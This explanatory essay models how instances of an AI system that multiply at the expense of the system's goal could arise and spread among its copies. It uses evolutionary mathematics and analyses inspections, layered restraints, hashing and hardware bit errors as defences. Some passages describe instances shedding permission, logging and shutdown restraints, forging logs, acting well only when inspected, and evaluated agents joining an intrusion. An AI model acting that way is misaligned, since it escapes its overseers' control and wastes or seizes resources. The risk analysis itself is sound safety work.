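# Selection for defectors in large populations of AI copies, and the analogy to cancer

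## What is the worry about defectors among an AI's copies?

An AI system is stored as files containing a program and the numbers set by training. Anyone who has the files can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context and memory. In a large population of instances, a few might come to differ from the original in ways that help them multiply. If their copies inherit these differences, they could eventually outnumber the instances that still serve the system's goal. This process is called "selection for defectors". It is usually compared to cancer, in which cells descended from the same fertilised egg as the rest of the body multiply at the body's expense.

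An AI might run as ten million instances that all start out identical. They would write its software, run its factories and keep its accounts, and start more instances when they had too much work. One instance might then change so that it favours making more of its own kind. It would start three helpers for a job the others would finish alone, and the helpers would inherit the change. It would still do its work more or less on time, and nothing about it would look broken.

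The figure of ten million is invented. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to a Reuters report by Soni from September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The population in the example is about 300 times larger.

The worry is that instances of an AI will come to differ from one another, that they will pass some of these differences to their copies, and that some of the inherited differences will affect how many copies an instance leaves. Over many rounds of copying, the variants that spread best would displace the ones that serve the goal of the AI that started the population. A defector is an instance whose inherited features make it spread at the expense of that goal. A lineage is an instance together with all its descendants, so the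 odd instance, its three helpers and everything the helpers go on to start make up one lineage.

An instance can be a defector even when the original goal is bad. Suppose the ten million instances are seizing power grids from the people who run them. An instance that neglects the seizure in order to multiply is still a defector. The people who run the grids might welcome this, or they might have to deal with the defector's copies as well as the seizure.

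A blunter version of the same fear circulates online under the name "thought cancer". In this scenario, swarms of humanoid robots build dams, data centres and more robots. Each robot is like a cell in a body, and sooner or later one drifts away from the common goal without being caught by the swarm's checks. The trigger might be unfamiliar sensor readings, a corrupted blueprint, a long run without a reset, or an attack by a rival. If the robot can also build robots, its lineage grows until the rest of the swarm runs short of resources. On this view the outcome is inevitable given enough time, even if humans endorse the system's goals, though good engineering might delay it for long enough to be useful. This is an informal conjecture with no model or data, and its claim of inevitability relies on the fact that evolution has never rid animals of cancer.

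### Lewontin's conditions

Biology offers a firmer basis for the worry than the analogy to cancer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, where fitness is the average number of successors a variant leaves). Fitness is also heritable, so parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same. While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also proposed new formulations.

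The conditions can apply to things other than individual organisms. Lewontin listed molecules, cells, populations and whole species as candidates, and he described the growth of tumours as natural selection among cells. A textbook treatment, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, reads a later version of his summary as a conditional statement: if a population has these properties, then it will evolve. The argument therefore applies to the ten million AI instances only if they meet the conditions. Lewontin remarked that biologists had readily accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, though almost nobody had verified it directly, so it is worth checking each condition in turn.

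Variation is the easiest condition to grant. The instances start from identical files, but each has its own memory and work history, and after a month of different jobs they are no longer the same. There is some evidence that instances working together can behave differently. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an evaluation by the developer OpenAI joined an intrusion into another company's systems, while investigators also recorded refusals and restraint. Nothing in the episode shows that these differences were heritable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI agents to vary in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan, mainly because many companies, armies and private users will adapt agents to their own needs. That reason applies only partly to copies of a single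 system.

The example assumes differential fitness, since the odd instance starts three helpers where others start none. Differential fitness does not require instances to compete for anything. Lewontin's illustration was two strains of bacteria growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the total rises, so selection has occurred even though neither strain has taken food from the other. Scarcity matters for harm, because when the number of computers is fixed, each surplus helper occupies a machine that an ordinary instance could have used to do the accounts.

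The worry then depends on whether the odd instance's habit is inherited. Lewontin's 1970 formulation requires a correlation in fitness between parent and offspring, which is more than a general resemblance. Helpers that pick up the odd instance's turns of phrase but start no more helpers than other instances do not meet this requirement. Suppose each new instance starts from the same stored original with a blank memory. The odd instance could start a thousand copies and none would share its habit. Its own fitness would be very high, but that of its copies would be average, so the lineage would have no lasting advantage. If the odd instance instead writes its habits into a file of working notes and hands the file to each helper, the habit becomes heritable, even though the system's program and trained numbers have not changed.

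Such an arrangement already exists in some products. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the risk of AI agents that spread beyond anyone's control, points out that agents like OpenClaw consist of a few text files, which an open-source framework runs by calling a language model. Copying the files copies the agent, and is far easier than stealing a leading model's weights and running them elsewhere. However, the copied agent still needs somebody's model to run on.

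Biologists would accept a file of notes as a form of inheritance, even though it is nothing like DNA. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he said that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons. Hendrycks goes further and does not require copying. He also counts imitating an earlier agent or reusing its training data, since the mathematics requires only some similarity between one version and the next. He reads the theory correctly, but a condition this easy to meet is less informative, because a faint resemblance between versions permits only weak selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has set much stricter requirements for selection whose effects accumulate.

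### Spreading without wanting to

The odd instance can "favour" making more of its own kind without scheming to, just as molecules with no intentions can come to dominate a mixture. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The mixture produced large quantities of RNA. Occasional copying mistakes gave rise to mutants, and under certain conditions the mutants multiplied faster and came to dominate. One mutant tolerated a substance that interferes with copying. With the substance present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the ordinary type. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

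Hendrycks makes the same point about AI. He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases an agent's propagation at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He uses this idea in a much broader argument about humans and AIs, which other writers dispute. In the ten-million case, the change could be as ordinary as a tendency to overestimate how much help a job needs. An instance with that tendency starts more helpers, which overestimate in the same way. The lineage grows even though every member is sincerely trying to get the accounts done.

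Intention likewise plays no part in Brennan and colleagues' mathematical model of AI copies under selection. Each copy chooses between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct. In every generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for all copies. Copies that took that action leave a fixed number of successors, and the rest leave none. If the environment rewards only finished tasks, as a badly designed training exercise might, copies that observe the rule leave no successors. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task therefore outgrows any lineage in which some copies observe the rule, and disregard for the rule becomes common.

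The model also shows that the greediest variant does not always win. Suppose the environment rewards pursuing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. A copy that always pursues the task has the best individual odds, at 80 percent, but a lineage made up entirely of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, even though a copy in it is rewarded only 68 percent of the time on average. These figures depend on strong assumptions, chiefly that every copy faces the same conditions and that the losing action leaves no successors. Still, they show that a single copy's odds are not enough to predict which lineage will be common a thousand generations later.

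### Malfunctions, factions and united betrayals

Defection is easy to confuse with other failures in a population of copies, such as malfunctions. If an instance malfunctions and deletes a database, the system restarts the instance, and the damage stops there because the fault doesn't pass to other instances. According to Soni's report, Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and of more than a billion decisions in August it blocked about one in 47,000. This figure counts individual actions, so it doesn't show whether the agents behind them multiplied or whether any of their copies inherited a tendency to do the same.

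A malfunction could start a defecting lineage if it made an AI instance copy itself. The online essay *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* imagines an AI that behaves as intended in all but one of every 100,000 outputs. Its users run it in loops, feeding each output back in as the next input. After a bad output, the model usually detects the problem on the next pass and refuses to continue, but one bad output in 100,000 leads it to keep producing bad outputs. A self-sustaining bad loop therefore appears once in ten billion runs, or about once a day at ten billion runs a day. Eventually one of these loops produces the idea of starting new loops with the same prompt, which become its descendants.

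The essay's probabilities are made up, and it offers no reason to think that real ones are close to them. But very rare events do become routine in a large enough population. A commenter called the result "AGI cancer" and objected that it would use up the operator's computing budget and then stop. Another replied that a loop might copy itself and go on producing useful work, so the operator would see no reason to intervene. The reply seems stronger than the objection in the ten-million case, because the odd instance there keeps the accounts more or less on time.

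A political split is different. Imagine that four million instances come to think the factories deserve more attention than the accounts, and they stop cooperating with the other six million. The outcome depends on argument, bargaining or force, and the balance can shift without anyone making new copies. The distinction is less clear when the opinions themselves spread from one instance to another. In the discussion of the loops essay, one participant imagined an AI emailing another with instructions to insert the email's text into the recipient's prompt and into every email the recipient sends. The text itself would then be a replicator, meaning something whose own features affect how many copies of it come to exist.

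Finally, all ten million instances might turn together on the humans who rely on them. Their agreement would make them dangerous, and this could be the worst outcome for the humans, but none of the copies would be a defector because they would all still serve the original goal.

### Why the question matters most for a singleton

How far defectors can spread depends partly on pressures from outside the population. If a company's instances use its computers to copy themselves, the company loses money and its competitors take its customers. Similar outside pressure limits some cheaters in biology, which are cells, insects or genes that gain copies at their group's expense. Lewontin cited a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, in which abnormal particles suppress the normal ones and so increase. A mould that carries only abnormal particles dies, so selection among moulds opposes selection among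 particles, and the mixture persists.

An AI that had taken control of the world would have no competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a power in that position a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can effectively control the major features of its domain and prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could be good, bad or neither. Bostrom allows that it could contain many independent agents with goals of their own, so the ten million instances could differ a good deal and still make up a singleton.

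A singleton has no outside rivals, so the main threat to it may come from within. Bostrom observed that when a state stagnates or ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, and that a bad singleton would face no such correction. Likewise, if a singleton is filling up with defectors, there is no healthier competitor to replace it, and any remedy has to come from its own members.

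Bostrom thought that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. An opposing argument holds that singletons limit themselves, because the copies they depend on would eventually defect. Bostrom's definition of a singleton already includes the power to put down internal threats, so it can't settle whether an AI would keep that power. An AI that had beaten every outside rival and then lost control of its ten million copies would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

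## When does a rare defector take over a population?

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection can change a population, but not how much or how fast. The ten million instances could meet all three conditions and still look much the same after a thousand years. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue "so long as there are limited resources and multiple competing actors" that can pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) responded by asking how much selection there would be. For a rare defector, the answer depends on how often defectors arise, how many avoid dying out early by chance, and how long the survivors take to spread.

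### The Price equation

The usual tool for measuring selection is an equation that George Price derived in London while reworking W. D. Hamilton's theory of why animals help their relatives. It gives the change in the average of some trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(v, z) + E(v × d)

Here z is the amount of the trait that an instance has, v is its relative fitness (its number of successors divided by the population's average), and d is the average trait of its successors minus its own trait. E is the average over all instances in the parent generation. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of v × z minus the average of v times the average of z. It is positive when instances with more of the trait leave more successors. The second part of the equation, the transmission term, corrects for imperfect inheritance.

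Suppose ten instances share ten machines. Two have the habit of starting too many helpers (z = 1) and eight do not (z = 0). In one generation, the two leave three successors each, while the other eight leave four between them. The total is still ten, so the average fitness is 1. The average of v × z is 6/10, or 0.6, and the average of v times the average of z is 1 × 0.2, so the covariance is 0.4. If every successor inherits its parent's behaviour, d is zero and so is the transmission term. The share of instances with the habit then rises by 0.4, from 20 percent to 60 percent.

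If half of the successors of the two odd instances lose the habit, d is −0.5 for those two instances and the transmission term is 6 × (−0.5) / 10, or −0.3. The habit's share then rises by only 0.1, to 30 percent. If every new instance starts from the stored original with a blank memory, d is −1 for the two odd instances and the transmission term is −0.6. The habit then disappears in one generation, even though each instance that had it left six times as many successors as each of the others.

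Unlike correlation, which measures only how reliably two quantities go together, covariance also depends on how much they vary. Suppose the two odd instances leave 1.04 successors each on average and the other eight leave 0.99. The habit still predicts fitness perfectly, so the correlation is still 1, but the covariance drops from 0.4 to 0.008, and the habit's share rises from 20 percent to only 20.8 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that reducing the range of variation also reduces the effect of selection. The operator of an AI population could therefore weaken selection without making its instances identical, for example by giving every job the same number of helpers.

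A rare trait also has little variation, because nearly every instance has the same value of z. If one instance in ten million leaves 1.1 successors where the others leave one, the covariance is about one in a hundred million. The trait is then expected to gain a tenth of an instance in the first generation.

The equation uses relative fitness, so effects that reach everyone equally cancel out. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that leads its carrier to save the whole species from extinction. This does not increase the gene's frequency, because everyone without it benefits just as much. Likewise, if a lineage of defectors ruins the accounts and the system loses half its machines, the defectors' share falls only if they lose more than half of their own.

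### Ten million instances and one defector per billion copies

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the system replaces all ten million instances once per generation, and that one copying in a billion produces a defector whose successors inherit the change. On average, this would produce 0.01 new defectors per generation, or about ten in 1,000 generations.

Most of the ten defectors' lineages would die out. Suppose a defector leaves 1.1 successors on average where an ordinary instance leaves one, so its selective advantage, s, is 0.1. In the standard models, the number of successors varies at random around this average, and about a third of such defectors leave none. Others leave one or two, and their lineages die out a few generations later. The statistician R. A. Fisher analysed this early stage in 1922. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he realised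 one can study the carriers of a new variant in isolation from the rest of the population while the variant is very rare.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found that a single carrier's lineage survives with a probability of about 2s if s is small. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (Viljoen, de Villiers et al., 2019) tested this rule by placing one carrier in a simulated population of 250,000 and running the simulation until the variant was either universal or extinct, 200,000 times for each value of s. The results followed Haldane's rule when s was small and the formula 1 − e^(−2s) when it was larger. For s = 0.1, the two formulas give 20 percent and 18 percent, so about two of the ten defectors would found lasting lineages.

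This survival rate might be wrong for software. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general rate as 2s divided by the variance in the number of successors. That variance is close to 1 in the classic model, but it need not be for an AI's instances. If defectors start helpers in rare, large batches, the variance might be 4, and only 5 percent of their lineages would survive. If every defector reliably leaves one successor and occasionally two, no lineage dies out by chance, and all ten survive. Orderly copying, which an operator might want for other reasons, therefore removes one obstacle to a new defector.

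Once a lineage has enough members, good and bad luck even out and its growth becomes predictable. With s = 0.1, the ratio of defectors to ordinary instances rises by 10 percent per generation. Defectors therefore go from one per ten million ordinary instances to equal numbers in about 169 generations, because 1.1^169 is about ten million. If copying happens continuously rather than in steps, it takes 161 generations. Surviving lineages tend to have had a lucky start, so they would typically reach equal numbers about a dozen generations sooner.

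For most of this time, the lineage is so rare that there is little to notice. After 100 generations it has about 14,000 members, or 0.14 percent of the population. It reaches 9 percent after 145 generations and half after 169. Viljoen and colleagues obtained a similar timescale for a human gene variant that lets adults digest milk. They also assumed an advantage of 0.1, and the variant took just over 200 generations to rise from a low level to 80 percent.

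A surviving lineage takes longer to appear than to spread. At 0.01 defectors per generation and a survival rate of one in five, the first lasting lineage appears after 500 generations on average, so defectors would be in the majority after roughly 670. That is a little under two years if the system replaces its instances daily, or four weeks if it replaces them hourly. The chance that no surviving lineage appears within 1,000 generations is about one in seven.

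Now suppose that each copying has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of producing a defector. The population then produces on average 10⁻²³ defectors per generation, or 10⁻²⁰ in 1,000 generations. Even with a new generation every second, the expected wait for the first defector is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. The size of the selective advantage doesn't matter in this case, because there are no defectors for selection to favor.

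The two cases differ only in the supply of defectors, which is also the hardest number to know. A very low rate for one cause of heritable change, such as copying errors, does not make defectors rare if another cause is far more common. A population 100 times larger produces 100 times as many defectors per generation, but each defector lineage needs only about 48 more generations to reach half the population.

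### Growth and turnover

If every instance of an AI copies itself once per round, the population passes ten million in the 24th round, which leaves defectors little opportunity to arise or spread. The expansion takes about ten million copyings, so if one copying in a billion produces a defector, there is a 1 percent chance that even one arises. A defector with a 10 percent advantage per round would increase its ratio to the others less than tenfold over 24 rounds. The exception is a defector that arises right at the start. One produced by the first copying would make up half the population without any help from selection, but the chance of that is one in a billion.

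Turnover, the replacement of instances that have ended, can go on indefinitely. A population that stays at ten million for 1,000 generations makes ten billion copies, a thousand times as many as it took to build the population. Yudkowsky similarly argued that competition for limited resources does not produce evolution unless a substantial fraction of the population keeps dying and making room. He therefore suggested measuring generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created.

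By that measure, a system that replaces 1 percent of its instances a day takes 100 days per generation. Defectors would then need more than 180 years, or 670 generations, to gain a majority. If the system never ended an instance and had no room for new ones, a defector could not spread unless it could shut others down. AI instances that start and stop with each job turn over very quickly, but this turnover counts as generations only if new instances inherit something from old ones.

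### Removing defectors as they appear

Inspections can stop a takeover without catching every defector. If defectors would leave an average of 1.1 successors each, catching one in ten before they can copy lowers that average to 0.99, so each lineage shrinks on average and eventually disappears. If they would leave three each, inspections have to catch more than two in three.

Diluting the population with fresh copies works by the same arithmetic. If one new instance in ten comes from a clean stored copy rather than an existing instance, the 1.1 becomes 0.99. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of people who regularly take in fresh gut microbes, which helps flush out old mutant varieties.

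However, removal alone does not eliminate defectors if new ones keep arising. Suppose ten arise per generation in a population of ten million, or one per million copyings, and inspections limit each defector to 0.5 successors on average. Each generation then contains about ten new defectors, five successors of the previous ten, 2.5 from the generation before that, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20. Each lineage dies out, usually within a few generations, but the population still contains about 20 defectors at any time.

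| Successors per defector | Defectors present, if 10 new ones arise per generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | no limit until they fill the population |

Even perfect inspection at the moment of copying leaves the ten defectors that have just arisen, and that number can fall only if fewer new defectors arise. Whether 20 defectors in ten million is tolerable depends on the work. If each one wasted three machines, the loss would be negligible, but 20 would be far too many if a single defector could copy the system's files to an outside computer.

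### Several safeguards instead of one

So far a single change has been enough to produce a defector. Suppose instead that an instance has three inherited restraints: it asks permission before it starts a helper, it logs every helper it starts, and it shuts itself down after a fixed period. It becomes a defector only if its lineage loses all three. In 1954 the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll worked out the mathematics of such cases to explain why cancer becomes so much more common with age. They assumed that a cell needs several separate changes to become cancerous.

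Suppose each of the three restraints has a one in a million chance of being lost at each copying. Suppose also that the losses are independent, that successors inherit them, and that losing one or two restraints doesn't affect how many successors an instance leaves. After 1,000 generations, every instance has 1,000 copyings in its line of descent, so the chance that it lacks a particular restraint is about one in 1,000. Each additional restraint therefore makes defectors about a thousand times rarer. If there were only one restraint, about 10,000 of the ten million instances would have lost it. With two, about ten instances would have lost both, and with three, the expected number that have lost all of them is 0.01.

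The protection from having several restraints weakens over time, because a lineage can lose them one at a time, thousands of generations apart. The expected number of defectors is roughly N × (u × t)^k, where N is the population size, u is the chance of losing a given restraint per copying, t is the number of generations and k is the number of restraints. With three restraints, ten times as many generations gives a thousand times as many defectors, so after 10,000 generations about ten instances would have lost all three. If something restored missing restraints at every copying, an instance would have to lose all three at once to become a defector, and the chance of that is 10⁻¹⁸ per copying.

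Inspections are useful even if they never eliminate the instances that have lost one restraint. Without removal, about 10,000 instances lack a given restraint after 1,000 generations, and each of them could lose a second. If inspections limit these instances to an average of 0.5 successors each, only about 20 exist at a time, and instances lose a second restraint 500 times less often.

The calculation is wrong if the restraints can fail together. Suppose all three depend on one settings file, and one copying in a billion corrupts that file in a way that the successors inherit. This is a thousand times rarer than the loss of any single restraint, but after 1,000 generations it would produce about ten defectors, compared with 0.01 from separate losses. Adding more restraints that read the same file would not change this number.

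It also fails if losing one restraint is already an advantage. Suppose that each loss raises an instance's number of successors by 10 percent. Ten instances per generation lose the first restraint, about two of their lineages survive, and after roughly 120 generations half of the population lacks it. (This is quicker than the earlier 169 generations because new lineages keep appearing.) The second loss can then occur in any of millions of instances, so it spreads in the same way, followed by the third. Most of the population would have lost all three restraints in under 400 generations, whereas without the partial advantages even one such instance would be unlikely after 1,000. The risk therefore depends both on the number of safeguards and on whether an instance that has escaped only one of them already leaves more copies.

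### Complex adaptations and lost off-switches

A defector that has merely lost a restraint is simple, but a more complex one, such as a lineage that recognises its own members, forges its logs and behaves well during inspections, would need many changes that work together. Yudkowsky's conditions are strict because they concern complex adaptations of this kind. Entities must replicate, and they must vary substantially both in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction. Inheritance must be accurate over long lines of descent, and a significant fraction of the breeding population must be newly born at frequent intervals. All these conditions must hold through many rounds.

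Yudkowsky used companies to show how a population can fail these tests while looking as if it evolves. Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes produce spin-offs, but a spin-off only loosely resembles its parent. If little resemblance remains after about four generations, selection can't build on anything that happened earlier than that. DNA, by comparison, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage can therefore take 768 generations to spread and still be there when another gene that depends on it arises. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky regarded this as a single round of sorting, much as the disappearance of stars that burn out quickly doesn't make later stars burn longer.

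His other case was a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Yudkowsky argued that such machines would vary too little to evolve, even though they could copy their instructions perfectly for thousands of generations. He cited a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that any error scrambles them and leaves the device with no working instructions to pass on. Some errors could still spread outside the instructions, for instance if a faulty robot arm builds arms with the same fault. He supposed that one such fault shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one in a hundred million. Under the formulas above, a single device with this fault would have about two chances in a hundred million of founding a lasting lineage, and that lineage would need some 1.6 billion generations to reach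 half of a population of ten million.

The devices would also soon stop producing new generations, because they would have used up all the material within reach and very few would die afterwards. Yudkowsky thought that less than one further generation might pass between the devices consuming the Earth and the death of the Sun. He found it frightening that nothing interesting would happen after that.

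The argument about turnover is sound and agrees with the arithmetic for AI instances. The argument about faulty arms is weaker, because Yudkowsky assumed the size of the advantage. He gave a reason to expect that random faults will rarely be useful, but no reason that a useful one would give an advantage of only a hundred-millionth. A fault that gave a 10 percent advantage would spread about as fast as the defectors in the earlier example, if the population kept renewing itself.

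Nick Bostrom replied in a comment under the essay that Yudkowsky's criteria might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but that selection can have important results without producing such structures. He imagined devices unwisely designed to keep copying themselves until a separate circuit switches the copying off. If a mutation in one device leaves its offspring without a working circuit, they and their descendants never stop copying, so a single step of selection is enough to have an important result. Bostrom added a case from the economist Robin Hanson, in which space colonists compete to expand and some burn up shared resources to move faster. These colonists might be very rare at first and never become more complex, but they would eventually dominate at the frontier.

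Bostrom's runaway device also takes over much faster than the defectors considered so far. A lineage with a 10 percent advantage per generation needs 169 generations, but here all the other devices have stopped copying, so the runaway's lineage outnumbers the ten million devices around it after about 24 doublings. If nothing destroys the devices, the lineage also can't die out by bad luck. This is the main exception to the rule that growth matters less than turnover. When a population limits its own copying and stays below the size its resources would support, the first lineage to exceed that limit fills the unused room.

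The reply applies only if the mutation occurs. If it occurs once per billion copyings, building ten million devices carries a 1 percent risk of a runaway, and building a million billion would produce about a million runaways. A designer can lower the risk by making errors in the instructions fatal to the device, as in the Foresight Institute's proposal, or by making the copying machinery depend on the off-switch, so that a device without the switch can't copy itself. The reply therefore applies most strongly to restraints that are separate from the copying machinery.

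Yudkowsky and Bostrom are both right that blind selection needs many rounds to build a complex adaptation. In the ten-million case, each new defecting trait takes about 670 generations to arise and spread, so ten traits that each depend on the last would take about 6,700. That is 18 years for an AI that replaces its instances daily, but only nine months for one that replaces them hourly, so Yudkowsky's argument is less reassuring for software than for machines that consume the Earth and then stop replicating. Another commenter under the essay said in 2007 that they worried more about rogue evolution in the devices' software than in their hardware, because software can replicate quickly and accurately through many rounds. Losing a restraint, however, takes only one change and then time to spread. The habit of overestimating how much help a job needs is an example of such a loss.

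AI instances also differ from nanodevices and bacteria in that they can design changes. Yudkowsky observed that companies owe their complex features mainly to human intelligence and only a little to selection through bankruptcy. An instance that can write software might likewise produce a complex change in a single step, and selection would then only have to spread it. The estimate of 6,700 generations applies to accidental changes, so it offers no reassurance about changes that an instance makes on purpose.

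## Could copying errors alone produce defectors?

In living things, copying errors are a major source of the inherited differences that selection acts on, so they are an obvious possible source of the first defector. The earlier examples assumed that copying produces a defector once in a billion times, or once in 10³⁰. If an AI starts every instance from a file it has checked, accidental copying errors should produce defectors far less often than even the lower of these rates. Processor errors while an instance is running are harder to rule out.

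### Copying DNA and copying files

A cell copies its DNA with enzymes called polymerases, which read one strand and add matching letters to a new one. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*, put the error rate of this first step at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 letters. A wrong letter fits badly and slows the enzyme. The end of the new strand then moves to a second site, which cuts the letter off. This proofreading makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate. Other enzymes then repair mismatches in the finished DNA, leaving about one error per 100 million to 10 billion letters.

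A human cell copies about 12.8 billion letters of DNA each time it divides. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, a paper on Agent Orange and a bone marrow disease, estimates that copying them without correction would produce about 120,000 errors. Proofreading reduces these to about 1,280, and repair leaves roughly one per new cell.

An AI with a trillion weights (the numbers set by training), each 16 bits long, would take up 16 trillion bits. At the lowest error rate of DNA copying, each copy of the AI would have about 1,600 wrong bits. Computers can do much better because they can compare each copy with the original and discard any faulty copy before running it.

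### How a computer catches a changed bit

The simplest protection is to keep three copies of the file and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance of having a given bit wrong, and the errors are independent. The vote is then wrong only if at least two copies have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². With five copies, the probability of a wrong vote is about 10⁻¹⁷.

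Error-correcting codes need less storage than full copies. One such code adds three check bits to four data bits, A, B, C and D. The first check bit records whether A, B and D contain an odd or even number of ones, the second does the same for A, C and D, and the third for B, C and D. If A flips, the first and second checks fail. If B flips, the first and third fail, if C flips, the second and third fail, and if D flips, all three fail. If a check bit flips, only its own check fails. Each of the seven possible flips gives a different pattern, so the pattern shows which bit to flip back. The code uses seven bits, where three full copies would use twelve.

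Two flips at once would make this code "correct" the wrong bit. The codes in computer memory usually repair one flip and detect two, but three or more can get past them, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

A cryptographic hash detects changes to a file but doesn't repair them. It converts a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash. The owner calculates the hash of the original and keeps it. Anyone who copies the file calculates the hash of the copy, compares the two, and fetches a fresh copy if they differ.

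There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so an altered file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing the hash check by accident. If ten million instances each received a damaged copy every second for the age of the universe, the expected number to pass would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵³.

Suppose that one copy in a thousand contains an error and that one error in a million makes a defector. Without a check, one copying in a billion would produce a defector, as calculated earlier, and the check reduces this to about one in 10⁸⁶. The check would also stop Bostrom's runaway device if the mutation that disables its off-switch happens while the instructions are being copied.

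These odds apply only to accidents, and only if the check runs. An intruder can defeat the check by replacing both the file and the stored hash, and an instance can bypass it by starting helpers without checking them. Losing a check can also make later errors more common. In *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, researchers deleted a repair gene from yeast that already lacked one form of proofreading, and the mutation rate rose 157-fold. It is therefore safer to have the receiving machine run the check than to leave it to the instance making the copy.

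### Errors made during computation

A processor can also get a calculation wrong without any sign of failure. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and teams at Google and Meta described processors with the problem in 2021. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports that such errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks, and that Meta had six incidents in a 54-day training run. The usual causes are ageing parts and manufacturing defects, which may show up only under heat or heavy load.

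Checking the stored file doesn't catch these errors, because the file is intact. Suppose an instance starts from a perfect copy and keeps working notes that tell it to "start 1 helper" for a large job. Computers store the character 1 as 00110001 and the character 3 as 00110011, so if the processor flips one bit while the instance is rewriting its notes, they may tell it to start 3 helpers instead. If the computer calculates the hash when it saves those notes, every later copy with the error will match, and the check would flag a copy that corrected it.

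One remedy is to do each calculation on two machines and compare the results. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, allows a test that takes less computation. The computer adds up the rows of the input, multiplies the total by the weights, and checks that the answer matches the sum of the output rows, apart from rounding. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) applied this test to the most sensitive layers, which account for about a third of the multiplication work, and recovered 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy lost to faults. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) developed methods that kept the training of two small models close to its normal course and added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. Such methods are useful but far less reliable than a hash.

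A fault can also affect several instances at once. Software that runs language models often processes a shared opening text once and reuses the stored result for every request that begins with it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) examines bit flips in this stored result, which can affect all of those requests. The maintainers of vLLM, one such program, declined the researchers' proposed patch because they thought the threat implausible in current deployments. Such a fault is only weakly heritable, since it disappears when the software discards the stored result.

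Faults during training are different because they change the original. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults while training a small model, and every faulty run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, often without a clear loss of performance. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise found that weights drifted while the usual measure of training progress stayed about the same. If an AI starts ten million instances from the altered weights, they all share the alteration, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Such faults could produce a defector only if instances kept training separately.

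### What a random change does to a model

Most random changes to a model have no noticeable effect, and most of the others damage it. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per trial in three open models with about four to nine billion weights each. Averaged over the three models, flips in the weights lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and by 5 points on the worst-affected programming task.

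The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, some of the bits form an exponent that sets the number's scale. Flipping the exponent's top bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311, while flipping the last bit changes the weight by less than 0.1 percent. Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in a model's intermediate results. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered the model's score on a test from 84 percent to 63 percent, but the score stayed above 80 percent when they flipped any other bit.

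In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the values that processor instructions use, including memory addresses. Across six smaller models, one flip gave an abnormal result in 21.7 percent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 percent. For most bit positions, nearly all the abnormal results from a single flip were crashes, and a crashed instance doesn't start helpers.

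Larger amounts of random damage can also have little effect. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers ran 500 trials, each time flipping bits in a small model's weights at a rate of three per 10,000. The model failed badly in 26 trials (5.2 percent) and stayed close to normal in most of the others.

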